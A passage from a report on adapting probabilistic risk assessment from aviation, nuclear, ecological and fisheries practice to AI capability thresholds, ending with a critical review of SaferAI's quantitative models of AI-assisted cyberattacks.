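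Nobody directly tests for a failure expected once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Engineers test individual parts, which fail much more often, and build in spares. If three independent hydraulic systems each fail once in 1,000 one-hour flights, all three fail on the same flight once in a billion flights. A few thousand hours of testing can check the failure rate of each system.

The calculation holds only if the three systems fail independently. If 1% of failures had a cause that disabled all three, the beta-factor model would give one total failure in 100,000 flights, 10,000 times the limit. In 1989 the fan in the tail engine of a DC-10 burst over Iowa, and the damage disabled all three hydraulic systems. The crash killed 112 people.

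Regulators do not rely on the calculation alone. As Touzet and colleagues point out, an airliner must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of takeoff, however rarely that happens. Regulators can also check the accident record. Airlines fly tens of millions of hours a year, so the record would show fairly quickly if system failures were destroying more than one aircraft per 10 million hours. It cannot confirm a rate of one in a billion for a single kind of failure, but it can expose a badly wrong assumption. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly correct a fault in the 737 MAX's flight controls. Two crashes within five months, which killed 346 people, showed that the assumption was wrong, and regulators grounded the aircraft.

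### How the estimates compared with experience

Core meltdowns are too rare to check an estimate quickly, so nuclear analysts also study near misses, which they call precursors. For each one, they estimate the probability of core damage given what actually went wrong. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes the first such program, which reviewed 19,400 incident reports from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 precursors, 52 of them significant. Three Mile Island had the highest probability, at 100%, followed by a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

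American plants have now run for about 5,000 reactor-years with one core melt, at Three Mile Island. At WASH-1400's rate, the expected number over that period is 0.25, and the chance of at least one is 22%. Half a century of American experience is therefore still compatible with the estimate, and also with a rate several times higher. Counting only the roughly 400 reactor-years up to the accident gives a rate of 1 in 400 per reactor-year, fifty times WASH-1400's figure, but ending the period with the accident makes the rate look too high.

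The worldwide record is worse. By March 2011, power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima melted five cores, or one per 2,900 reactor-years, which is about three times the rate the American goal would allow. The comparison is rough because that goal never applied to Soviet or Japanese plants, and because three of the five cores melted in the same accident, at Fukushima.

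The owner of the Fukushima plant had prepared for a tsunami of about 6 meters, but a wave of about 14 meters flooded the site and knocked out emergency power for several reactors at once. A fault tree that treated the generators as independent would underestimate the chance of such a common-cause failure, because it would multiply their separate failure probabilities. Company staff had calculated in 2008 that a wave of over 15 meters was possible, so an event tree could have included one, but managers asked for further study. The accident also forced more than 100,000 people from their homes, a harm not covered by the American goals, which count only deaths.

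The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, complained mainly about omissions like this. It objected to two assumptions in risk studies that better data on pumps would not correct. The studies assumed that reactor vessels could not break, although brittleness had forced the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts to close, and that workers made far fewer mistakes than they do.

Before the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 flights, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, pointed out that the managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. After the accident, NASA took probabilistic analysis more seriously, and a 1995 study estimated the chance at between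 0.7% and 0.8%. The shuttles flew 135 times in total, and two were lost, a rate of 1.5%. That rate is about twice the 1995 estimate and about 1,500 times the managers' figure.

The engineers and managers worked on the same vehicle, but the managers had a program to defend. An AI company that estimates the risk of its own model is in a similar position, which is a good reason to collect its engineers' estimates separately.

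### Using these methods for AI

Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, bring the nuclear approach to AI systems. Assessors list a system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it has access to. They then reason forward from these to possible harms, as in an event tree, and backward from harms to causes, as in a fault tree. For misuse, they multiply three terms:

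P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

Because the figures are uncertain, they are grouped into broad bands, with six levels of severity and nine of likelihood. These bands are enough for deciding which dangers to study first, but less helpful for setting a threshold. In the earlier example with five capability levels, raising every estimate tenfold moved the threshold from level 3 to level 1, and an error of that size can go unnoticed within a broad band.

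Writing down the assumptions is useful even when the numbers are poor. The Lewis group could criticize WASH-1400 in detail because Rasmussen's team had published its calculations, though they were hard to follow. Rankings are also fairly robust to bad numbers, since an error that affects every path equally doesn't change their order. A company can also use surrogate limits if it publishes the conditional probability behind them and rechecks it.

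AI lacks comparable failure data, though. Engineers know how often valves stick because thousands of valves have stuck, but there are no AI-assisted catastrophes on record. AI systems also change faster than reactors. NUREG-1150 called such studies snapshots in time, and its study of Surry came 15 years after the previous one. AI companies replace their models within months, and users change what a model can do by giving it new tools.

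The most serious difference is that attackers, unlike valves, can respond to a safeguard by switching methods. Suppose attackers divide evenly between two methods, one that works 10% of the time and one that works 8%, so that they succeed 9% of the time on average. A safeguard that blocks the first method would cut this to 4% if nobody switched, but if everyone who used the first method moves to the second, they still succeed 8% of the time. A fault tree with fixed probabilities would put the safeguard's benefit at five percentage points instead of one.

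Nuclear analysts faced the same problem with sabotage, and WASH-1400 left sabotage out. American regulators instead specify an attacking force, including its size, weapons and inside help, and require plants to be able to defeat it. This rule is deterministic, meaning that a plant must meet it regardless of how likely the attack is. Touzet and colleagues found some mixture of deterministic and probabilistic rules in all five industries they examined. The US Navy's submarine safety program goes furthest toward deterministic rules, and does not accept probabilities as evidence for certification because nobody can verify them.

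Touzet and colleagues want AI to have both kinds of rule, but they warn that developers cannot give strong guarantees while they train models whose workings they cannot explain. They therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety developers can prove. A company can adopt the rule about attackers without waiting for such proofs. It can specify a team's skill, budget and time, hire people who match the description, and release the model only if they fail. Karnofsky's condition that a determined user should "reliably fail" is close to such a rule but does not specify the user.

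## What ecological risk models learned

Ecologists who model risk have far fewer records than engineers keep on valves. A river may have only a few dozen fish surveys, and its fish may be declining because of a dam, farm runoff, introduced species or all of these. Yet someone has to decide every year how much water to release. Hart and Pollino (2009), in *Bayesian modelling for risk-based environmental water allocation*, describe this problem in Australia, where farms and other users had rights to more water than many rivers could spare. Because the rivers were already degraded, Hart and Pollino favored acting on imperfect knowledge and refining the decisions as evidence arrived. AI companies are in a similar position, except that ecologists can often check a prediction within a few years.

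### Native fish in the Goulburn River

Many environmental Bayesian networks relied on expert judgment alone, and the available data were often too sparse to fill the probability tables. In *Parameterisation and evaluation of a Bayesian network* (2007), Pollino, Woodberry and colleagues developed a way to combine expert judgment with data. Their example was the native fish of the Goulburn catchment in Victoria, Australia, which have declined in the lower river over the past century.

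An early version of the network, from 2005, covered 23 sites and predicted the abundance and diversity of native fish one and five years ahead. These measures were surrogates, like the nuclear limit on core damage, because nobody had data on how many young fish were joining the population. The team filled some tables from survey data alone. For each of the 13 variables below, experts supplied a table and stated their confidence in it, and the team then adjusted the table using the surveys.

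| Variable | Experts' confidence | Final weight of the experts' table |
|---|---|---|
| Water quality | higher | 24 |
| Hydraulic habitat (the flow of the water) | higher | 24 |
| Structural habitat | higher | 1 |
| Change in water temperature | higher | 1 |
| Flooding of the floodplain | higher | 1 |
| Connectivity (whether fish can move along the river) | higher | 12 |
| Biological potential | lower | 5 |
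| Change in the fish community | lower | 1 |
| Potential recruitment of young fish | lower | 3 |
| Migratory species | lower | 16 |
| Current diversity | lower | 2 |
| Future abundance | lower | 6 |
| Future diversity | lower | 5 |

The weight is the number of imaginary surveys that the experts' opinion counts as. Suppose, with invented figures, that experts give a 70% chance of low abundance under certain conditions, and that 5 of 14 real surveys under those conditions found low abundance. With a weight of 6, the combined estimate is

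(6 × 0.70 + 5) / (6 + 14) = 0.46

A weight of 24 would make it 0.57, because the surveys would count for less. Many surveys had gaps, so the software estimated the missing values from the current tables, recalculated the tables, and repeated this until the figures stabilized.

The team chose the weights by trial and error. They raised the experts' weight when the surveys changed a table in ways that looked unrealistic, and lowered it when the surveys changed a table very little. This keeps a handful of odd surveys from distorting a table, but it also gives experts the most influence where the data differ most from their judgment. That would be dangerous in a company whose experts expect its model to be safe. The final weights barely reflect the experts' stated confidence. For example, three of the six tables they were more confident about ended with a weight of 1.

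The network indicated that fish at the four sites in the upper catchment were under stress, mainly because of changes in water temperature and flow. Farther down, the main influences were the potential for new young fish, current fish numbers, murky or oxygen-poor water, and flow. The differences between sites broadly matched those in the fish surveys.

To test the network, the team trained it on a random 80% of the 949 survey records and used it to predict the rest. It was wrong about abundance 5.8% of the time and never wrong about diversity. But the records hardly varied, so a network that always gave the most common answer might have done nearly as well. A random split also tends to put records from the same site in both groups, so the test cannot show how the network would perform on a new river. The team recognized that the test was of limited use and wanted further field tests before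 and after changes in river management.

In *Bayesian network models for environmental flow decision making in the Daly River*, Chan, Hart and colleagues (2012) built networks for two fish species, barramundi and sooty grunter, to help decide how much water farms could take from the river, in northern Australia, during the dry season. Most of the relationships in the networks came from expert opinion. When the team compared the predictions with recent field data, the errors were 20% to 30%.

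Errors of that size may be acceptable for water policy. *Creating simple predictive models in ecology, conservation and environmental policy* (2024) notes that policymakers often need only a basic prediction, such as whether a population will keep growing. Such a prediction would not be enough to derive a capability threshold from a numerical risk limit.

### How often modelers test their networks

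Reviewers have complained for years that Bayesian belief networks are poorly tested. *Bayesian belief networks in environmental modelling* (Newton, 2009) found a widespread lack of rigorous tests across 50 publications. *Applications of Bayesian belief networks in water resource management* (Phan, Smart and colleagues, 2016) reported that 27% of the applications reviewed did not discuss the model's performance, and another 60% relied on sensitivity analysis and the opinions of experts or stakeholders to assess it.

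*Bayesian Networks in Environmental Risk Assessment* (Kaikkonen, Parviainen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 72 studies and concluded that a "high portion" still did not validate their models. Many modelers ran a sensitivity analysis, but mostly to find out which factors mattered, and a network can respond strongly to the right factors and still be wrong about the level of risk. More than 30% of the studies did not explain how the modelers had divided variables into states such as "low" and "high". An AI company that omitted this information would be leaving out the definition of its threshold. Only two of the 72 models were reported to be in use when the studies appeared.

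Validation may be more common outside ecology, or becoming more common. Barons, Hanea and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting Standards for Bayesian Network Modelling*, tested a reporting checklist on 15 papers from several fields, and nearly 60% of them described some validation. The sample is too small to establish a trend.

Marcot, Steventon and colleagues (2006), in *Guidelines for developing and updating Bayesian belief networks applied to ecological modeling*, divide building a network into three stages and illustrate them with a model of where researchers are likely to catch northern flying squirrels. Modelers first turn a diagram of causes into a working "alpha" network. It becomes a "beta" network after experts have reviewed it and the modelers have tested it against recorded cases. The modelers then use new validation data to produce the final "gamma" version. *Good practice in Bayesian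 network modelling* (2012) describes an alpha network as suitable only for internal use and warns against overselling inadequately tested models.

By this standard, Pilditch's network for misaligned AI is an alpha network, since some of its figures were placeholders and there are no recorded catastrophes to test it against. A model of AI-assisted phishing could reach a later stage, because phishing attacks are common and companies count them. It would help if developers labeled each part of a risk model with the stage it had reached.

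### Validity tests for networks built by experts

Modelers often check a Bayesian network built from expert judgment by asking the same experts whether they agree with it. Pitchforth and Mengersen (2013), in *A proposed validation framework for expert elicited Bayesian Networks*, point out that experts seldom disagree with their own judgment. They ran into this problem while modeling how long passengers take to get through Australian airports. To validate such networks, they borrowed seven kinds of validity from psychologists, who also measure things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence.

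| Kind of validity | Question |
|---|---|
| Nomological | Does the model fit in with published research on the subject? |
| Face | Does it look right to experts, ideally ones who did not build it? |
| Content | Does it include every relevant factor and every possible state? |
| Concurrent | Do parts of it match the same parts of related models? |
| Convergent | Does it resemble models of similar systems? |
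| Discriminant | Does it differ from models of unrelated systems? |
| Predictive | Does it behave like the real system, including in extreme conditions? |

The tests have no pass marks, and Pitchforth and Mengersen treat validity as something that evidence supports gradually. Some of the tests are weak for a new subject like AI risk. If every published model omits the same route to harm, a new model that omits it too will do well on convergent validity.

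Content validity is easy to apply to a capability threshold. Pitchforth and Mengersen give the example of a variable whose states are "above twelve people" and "below twelve people", which leaves out exactly twelve. The cyber thresholds that Jackson and colleagues collected have similar gaps. Amazon's threshold covers moderately skilled attackers, and Microsoft's covers attackers with low to medium skill. A model that helped only experts might cross neither, although expert attackers can do the most damage.

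In an extreme-conditions test, the analyst sets a variable to a value for which the right answer is obvious. For example, if no passengers arrive at an airport, the network should put the probability that any get through at zero. The three-variable network of capability, attempt and harm at the start of this report does badly on this test. Suppose a model could carry out any cyberattack unaided and anyone could use it for free. The network would still put the probability of severe harm at 3%, because "capability present" is its highest capability state. At the other extreme, most attacks should fail if defenders have fixed every flaw in their software, but the network can't represent this because it has no variable for defenses. An analyst can find both faults in minutes without any data.

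A more demanding test checks discriminant validity. The analyst shows experts several versions of a model, only one of which contains the original panel's answers, and asks them to identify it. A company could do this with its table of risk at each capability level, adding versions in which every risk is ten times higher or lower, a difference that can be enough to move the threshold. If a second panel could not identify the original table, the experts' shared knowledge would be too weak to determine the threshold. Even if the panel did identify it, the experts might all be wrong.

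Ecologists still rely on experts where measurements are scarce. Franklin (2026), in *Implementing Bayesian network models using expert elicitation*, uses a Bayesian network based on expert judgment to assess whether fish can get past partial barriers in rivers. Ecologists have also improved how they question experts, most notably by helping to develop the IDEA protocol.

### Harvest control rules

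Fisheries managers have gone further and tied their estimates to commitments. A harvest control rule sets in advance how much fishers may catch at each measured size of a fish stock. For many bottom-dwelling fish off the US Pacific coast, the allowed catch starts to shrink when the stock falls below 40% of its unfished size and reaches zero at 10%. The rule is an if-then commitment that tightens gradually, so it avoids much of the Berkeley group's objection to yes-or-no cut-offs.

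As an invented example, suppose a fish stock would weigh 100,000 tonnes without fishing, and fishers may take up to 20% of it a year while it is healthy. Below 40,000 tonnes, the permitted rate falls in a straight line, reaching zero at 10,000 tonnes.

| Measured stock | Permitted rate | Allowed catch |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 tonnes | 20% | 10,000 tonnes |
| 25,000 tonnes | 10% | 2,500 tonnes |
| 15,000 tonnes | 3.3% | 500 tonnes |
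| 8,000 tonnes | 0% | none |

Halving the stock from 50,000 to 25,000 tonnes cuts the catch by three-quarters. Because everyone knows this beforehand, managers do not have to negotiate the size of the cut during a crisis.

The measurement may be wrong, however. If 50,000 tonnes is equally likely to be too high or too low, a catch of 10,000 tonnes has a 50% chance of exceeding 20% of the real stock, which counts as overfishing here. Managers can reduce that chance with a buffer:

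allowed catch = 10,000 × e^(−zσ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measurement error on a logarithmic scale, and z comes from the bell curve and depends on the chance of overfishing that managers accept. With a σ of 0.36, the results are:

| Accepted chance of overfishing | z | Allowed catch |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 10,000 tonnes |
| 45% | 0.13 | 9,560 tonnes |
| 20% | 0.84 | 7,390 tonnes |
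| 5% | 1.64 | 5,530 tonnes |

American guidelines allow up to a 50% chance of overfishing, and managers on the Pacific coast have often used 45%, which reduces the catch by only about 4%. These managers also used a σ of 0.36, which Ralston and colleagues derived in 2011 by comparing repeated assessments of the same 17 stocks. The assessments differed from each other about twice as much as the typical uncertainty calculated within a single assessment would suggest. If σ were 0.72, a buffer calculated with 0.36 to limit the chance of overfishing to 20% would leave it at 34%.

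AI companies could estimate their own σ the same way, by having several teams test the same model independently and comparing the results. But the fisheries formula is a percentile rule, so it is better suited to a stock that can recover from one bad year than to catastrophes.

### Whether managers followed the rules

Governments have often set catch limits higher than their scientists advised. Carpenter and colleagues found that between 2001 and 2015, European ministers set about seven in ten catch limits above the scientific advice, and that limits overall exceeded the advice by an average of 20%. For bluefin tuna in the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean, scientists advised a catch of about 15,000 tonnes in 2006. Governments agreed on 29,500 tonnes for the following year, and fishers probably took about twice that. Under pressure from conservation groups and a proposed trade ban, governments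 cut the limit to below 15,000 tonnes from 2010 and enforced it better. The stock grew strongly, and in 2022 governments adopted a formal harvest rule.

The United States removed some of this discretion. Under a 2006 law, regional councils must set yearly catch limits no higher than their scientific advisers recommend. By the end of 2023, 94% of American stocks with a known status were not subject to overfishing, and 50 stocks had recovered since 2000. The law does not fully explain these results, since some recoveries began before it and good ocean conditions helped others. Still, the contrast with Europe suggests that a limit works better when the people under pressure to raise it cannot do so alone. This is a concern for AI capability thresholds, which most AI companies can rewrite on their own.

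Following a catch rule does not guarantee that a fish stock will recover, because the estimates used in the rule can be wrong. In the Gulf of Maine, catches of cod mostly stayed within the quotas, but scientists had repeatedly overestimated the stock, so the quotas were too high. By 2014 the spawning stock was only about 3% or 4% of the managers' target. Pershing and colleagues argued in 2015 that the assessments had failed to allow for rapidly warming water, which reduced the number of young cod. Other fisheries scientists disputed their analysis, but on either view the stock estimates were wrong.

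### Triggers in conservation

Conservationists call a preset point for action a decision trigger. Without one, people can go on collecting data while a species disappears. Surveys from the 1990s onward documented the decline of a small bat, the Christmas Island pipistrelle. Scientists urged the Australian government to start breeding the bats in captivity, but it did not approve an attempt to catch them until July 2009. By then the team could find only one bat, which they never caught and last detected that August.

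A trigger would have given the scientists a date or a number to hold the government to, but governments can ignore triggers too. The vaquita, a porpoise found only in Mexico's Gulf of California, drowns in nets that fishers set for other species. In 2020 Mexico banned all fishing in the area where most of the last vaquitas lived, and in 2021 it published a scale of responses based on how many boats entered. The strictest responses included closing nearby waters. That November, observers counted more than 100 boats in the area on one day, well above the highest trigger, and the government did not impose the closures it had promised.

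Part of the problem was that the response would have cost many fishing families their income, and the government had to choose to impose that loss each time. In 2022 the Mexican navy sank 193 concrete blocks with hooks that snag nets in the protected area. The blocks and additional patrols reduced net fishing there by more than 90%. The blocks kept working without officials having to make a new decision each time a boat arrived. An AI company can get some of the same benefit by making strong safeguards the default and requiring a decision to remove them, so that delay or disagreement leaves the safeguards in place.

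## Models of AI-assisted cyber attack

Cyberattacks are frequent enough for analysts to count, so they are well suited to testing a conditional risk model for AI. SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how companies manage AI risk, has done the most detailed work. It began in March 2025 by modeling one step of one attack, and by December it had built Bayesian networks for nine kinds of attack.

### From a puzzle to a probability

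The first attempt was the malware pilot, which took its puzzles from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises. Murray and colleagues drew a curve through the experts' answers to relate the hardest puzzle a model could solve to a criminal group's chance of creating working malware. Professional forecasters had put the baseline chance at 25%. The experts raised it to 30–35% for the best models of the time and to 40–65% for a model that could solve the whole benchmark.

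The second range is so wide mainly because the two groups of experts disagreed. Ranking the puzzles by the fastest human team's time also caused a problem. The third puzzle had taken human teams about three times as long as the second, but the experts' average estimate fell from about 36% for the second to 35% for the third. One expert thought the third puzzle was more tedious than creative, so solving it was weaker evidence that a model could help criminals.

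### Nine attacks and four factors

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, went from one step to whole attacks. For each scenario, they estimated

expected yearly damage = number of actors × attempts per actor × P(success) × damage per success

As an invented example, suppose 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected damage is $50 million a year. If AI raises each of these four numbers by half, the damage rises about fivefold, to roughly $250 million, even though no single increase looks alarming.

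To estimate P(success), SaferAI divides an attack into as many as 14 steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The attack fails if any step fails. Experts estimate each step on the assumption that the previous one succeeded. This matters because some targets are weak at every step. Suppose half of all companies are badly defended, and each of three steps works 90% of the time against them and 10% of the time against the others. Each step then works 50% of the time overall, and multiplying the three figures gives the attack a 12.5% chance of success. Conditioning each step on the one before gives 34%, close to the true figure of 36.5%.

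### Testing a reviewer with false estimates

SaferAI based its estimates of the risk without AI on past incidents, police and government data, and security company reports. A specialist then reviewed each scenario. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a test of this review, in which the researchers secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities in a ransomware scenario, rewrote the reasons given for them to match, and sent the whole scenario to a reviewer.

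The reviewer objected to all three changed probabilities, but the researchers had warned that some values might be false, and two of the objections were mild. One probability had been raised from 50% to 85%. The reviewer called this "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. Another had been raised from 70% to 90%, which the reviewer also found "a little high". Together, these two increases would more than double the attack's chance of success. The third probability had been lowered from 90% to 25%, and the reviewer did not expect that step to be a serious obstacle.

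The test suggests that reviewers, at least alert ones, can catch large errors. It also suggests that an analyst should re-estimate a figure when a reviewer mildly objects to it. The suggested 60% lies between the original and the false value, so the false value may have acted as an anchor. Asking reviewers for their own estimates before showing them SaferAI's would reduce any anchoring.

### The hardest task a model can solve

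The December study used Cybench and a second benchmark, BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws that companies had paid outsiders to report. For each factor, the researchers picked the more relevant benchmark and about five of its tasks, from easy to hard. They then adapted the pilot's question, asking how likely a step was to succeed if a given task was the hardest a model could solve. For factors that weren't about a step's success, they asked how many groups would attack, how often, or how much damage they would do.

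A task counts as the "hardest" a model can solve if the model solves it more than 90% of the time, also solves the easier tasks, and usually fails at harder ones. Experts also have to infer what else such a model could do, so each answer combines a guess about the model's wider abilities with a guess about what criminals would achieve with them. Two experts can therefore give the same number for quite different reasons.

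Real models do not solve tasks in a neat order, so they can only be placed on the scale approximately. Murray and colleagues based their "current" capability level on the best scores as of October 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the Cybench tasks, and the best BountyBench score was 12.5%. In May 2024, GPT-4o had solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks. The researchers also defined a "saturated" level for a hypothetical model that can reliably solve every task in both benchmarks.

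The October 2025 level is now well behind the frontier. OpenAI's Astra has since built working chains of exploits against hardened software, so the saturated level is probably a better guide to the strongest models of late 2026. That level is the top of the scale, however, so a model that only just solves every task gets the same estimate as one that could do far more. Telling them apart would require harder benchmarks and another round of questions.

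### Nine experts and one scenario

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the full study, and nine agreed to take part. They followed the two-round IDEA protocol, with experienced forecasters leading the discussion. The experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, but each of them still had to estimate ten factors at five capability levels. That made 50 estimates per person in each round, all with ranges and reasons. The exercise cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks.

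The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the tasks became harder. Part of the difference arises because probabilities cannot exceed 100%. A step that already succeeds 60% of the time can improve by two-thirds at most, while the number of attackers could rise tenfold. The disagreement still matters for setting a threshold, because tripling the estimated number of attackers triples the expected damage.

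An expert whose answer is far from everyone else's should usually give a wide range. For each expert, the researchers measured the correlation between the width of the ranges and the distance from the group's average. It varied from 0.08 to 0.80, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts hardly adjusted their ranges. The correlation doesn't measure accuracy, since the whole group could be wrong. Two experts also gave odd answers. One gave a figure only a third as large as the baseline on the page, and the other gave the same estimate for all five tasks.

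### Sampling one expert at a time

To combine the answers, a program repeatedly picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values together. This avoids the distortion of averaging experts' answers one factor at a time. It also preserves their disagreement, so if one expert expects 40 successful attacks a year and another expects 2, the combined forecast includes both possibilities.

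For each quantity, the program fits a curve whose average depends on its lowest, most likely and highest values:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

An expert who thinks 100 groups is most likely, but allows for anything from 50 to 450, is therefore counted as expecting 150. The long upper tail pulls the average up, and this affected the results.

### Results for the nine scenarios

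SaferAI grades attackers from 1 (hobbyists) to 5 (the most capable states). The last column compares the expected damage at the October 2025 capability level with the baseline.

| Attacker's grade | Target | Attack | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Organizations with money or valuable data | Phishing | Higher, with the largest rise |
| 2 | Same | Data theft | Higher |
| 2 | Same | Stealing access to sell to other criminals | Higher |
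| 3 | Same | Overloading online services | Higher |
| 3 | Small companies | Ransomware | Higher |
| 3 | Large companies | Ransomware | Lower |
| 4 | Small infrastructure sites | Sabotage | Higher |
| 4 | Large infrastructure sites | Sabotage | Higher |
| 5 | Targets of interest to states | Espionage | Lower |

Estimated damage was higher in seven of the nine scenarios, and the estimates rose again at the saturated level. But SaferAI chose the scenarios partly because its researchers expected AI to help, so they are not a representative sample of cyberattacks.

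The two decreases are even weaker evidence. SaferAI had the resources to consult human experts for only one scenario, so language models estimated AI's effect in the others. They often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. In the example above, suppose a language model raises the most likely number of groups from 100 to 110 but gives a range of only 80 to 140. The average falls from 150 to 110, so expected damage drops by more than a quarter even though the language model predicted that AI helps attackers.

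The estimators also argued that AI tools would cause "operational friction" for skilled attackers. SaferAI's published instructions had told them to allow for the time people lose correcting a model's errors, and stressed that this makes failure more likely. The estimators may be right about the friction, but the instructions may have led them to report some of it.

No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios. SaferAI calculated each factor's share of the increase from how much it multiplied the damage. For example, if AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled their success rate, the damage would double three times. Two of those doublings would come from the success rate, so it would account for two-thirds of the increase. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because the estimators thought that more attempts would attract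 the police.

SaferAI also looked at whether AI lets criminals move on to larger victims. It found no clear evidence of this for ransomware. For sabotage, a saturated model led more attackers to target large sites, but successful attacks on large sites grew less than those on small ones.

### Language models as simulated experts

SaferAI's estimators were five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, each playing a security specialist with a different background. On the scenario that people had also judged, their probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the quantities are multiplied together, being 70% lower on two of the three makes the total eleven times smaller. The human experts predicted a much larger increase in total risk than the models did, in some cases more than ten times larger.

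Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. In earlier tests, the simulated experts resembled the more cautious of the two human groups in the malware pilot, which doubted that performance on well-defined puzzles is good evidence about real, messier crimes. If the less cautious group was right, the results for the other eight scenarios are too low. The estimators sometimes gave a lower risk for a harder task. Unless SaferAI ranked the tasks wrongly, this makes little sense, because a model that can solve the harder task can by definition also solve the easier one.

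In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested simulated experts on questions with known answers. They hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, showed a simulated panel the other systems' scores, and asked it to estimate the missing one. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 on the panel, the correlation between estimates and true scores was at least 0.91 on each of three benchmarks. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other scores.

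When the researchers hid the names of the systems and the benchmark, the correlation for Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22. The panels had therefore been using what they knew about particular AI systems, not just extending a pattern in the numbers. They were less good at judging their own uncertainty. Their ranges contained the true score 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Predicting a benchmark score is also much easier than predicting how many criminals will use a model, for which nobody has the true answer.

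Lorenz and Fritz then reran both of SaferAI's studies with simulated panels. The panels agreed with the human experts on most questions and disagreed most about open-ended counts. The researchers read the panels' reasons and traced one persistent gap in the ransomware study to an ambiguity about what the question told people to assume. They reworded the question, asked it again and got consistent answers. SaferAI could not easily have called back its nine experts to do this. Being able to ask again seems a better reason for using simulated experts than their accuracy. The check is not fully independent, since Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's December report.

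### What the networks leave out

When an attacker has several routes to the same goal, SaferAI combines them without a leak term for unknown routes. Omitting that term makes attacks look less likely to succeed, but it can also exaggerate how much AI helps. Suppose two known routes work 20% and 30% of the time, and AI raises the first to 40%. The chance that at least one works goes from 44% to 58%, a relative increase of about a third. Adding unknown routes that work 10% of the time, with or without AI, changes those figures to 50% and 62%, a relative increase of about a quarter.

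In the network, the four main factors are also independent of each other once an expert and a capability level are fixed. In reality, successful attacks attract more attackers. If AI doubled the success rate and the higher profits drew in 50% more attackers, damage would triple, but a network without that link would only double it. SaferAI considered using copulas to model such links but left them out for simplicity, since experts would have to estimate the extra parameters. The network also keeps defenses fixed, which pushes the damage estimates upward.

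The two benchmarks do not cover every skill used in the nine kinds of attack. Neither tests persuasion, although the largest increase at the October 2025 level was in phishing. For the phishing scenario, the estimators had to infer a model's skill at deceiving people from its skill at breaking software.

SaferAI also assumes that attackers can use the AI model without restrictions, which is a problem for judging whether a company's safeguards are good enough. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the damage estimate by the probability that an attacker gets full access. In the four-factor example, damage was $50 million without AI and $250 million with it. If safeguards keep out 80% of attackers, multiplying $250 million by 20% gives $50 million, as though the safeguards had removed all the added risk. But attackers who cannot use the model can still attack without it. Adding 80% of the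 $50 million baseline to account for them brings the total to $90 million.

Most risk thresholds are not defined by expected damage either. Expected damage of $50 million a year could mean a hundred losses of $500,000 each year, or a 5% annual chance of a single $1 billion disaster. Only the disaster would reach the level of harm in California's law. SaferAI's researchers recommend modeling such extreme losses separately.

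They also advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and consider the models more useful for ranking risks and seeing whether those risks are rising or falling. This advice is sensible, but the two decreases show that even the direction of a change can result from the shape of a range. A company could use the networks now to find out which estimates matter most, but not to decide that a model is safe to release.

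### Asking experts for the total

Analysts could instead skip most of the steps, show experts everything known about a new model rather than just two benchmark scores, and ask how much damage it will cause in a year. Experts can then account for effects that a chain of multiplications leaves out. Attackers will put in more effort if attacks become more profitable, and companies will spend more on defense if losses grow. Defenders can use the same AI to find flaws first, although they may find them faster than anyone can fix them. Governments may intervene if the damage becomes severe. Any of these effects could change the total more than a better estimate of one step would.

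Supporters of direct estimates also distrust the agreement experts reach on narrow questions. If experts agree on every step but not on the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine. Multiplying their answers in a structure the organizers chose hides that disagreement.

One reason to ask experts detailed questions is that participants in SaferAI's workshops said narrow questions were easier to reason about, although they often pictured different situations even when answering these. An expert who estimates the total has to imagine the attackers, the victims and the defenses at once, and nobody else can see what the expert assumed. Some older research found that people estimate better when they break a problem into parts, though not for problems like this one. A company also can't learn from a single total which safeguard would reduce it.

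*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges a drawback of more detailed models. An analyst who splits a step into parts has to name particular routes and will miss some real ones. An expert judging the whole step might have allowed for those routes without thinking about each one.

The objection about missing effects seems stronger when estimating the size of the total, because attackers and defenders clearly react to each other. The detailed model is more useful for choosing safeguards. An analyst can use both, asking experts for a direct estimate first so that the calculated total does not anchor them. The direct estimate then works like the redundant questions that expose incoherence. If the network's total is $250 million and the experts say $1 billion, the analyst can ask them what is missing from the network.

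Later attack data could help test one of SaferAI's ransomware models, which predicts that each criminal group will attack much more often once AI masters BountyBench. The predicted increase is large enough for security firms to notice, so if none appears, the model needs revising. An increase would be harder to interpret, since attacks might rise for other reasons.

### The Berkeley phishing network

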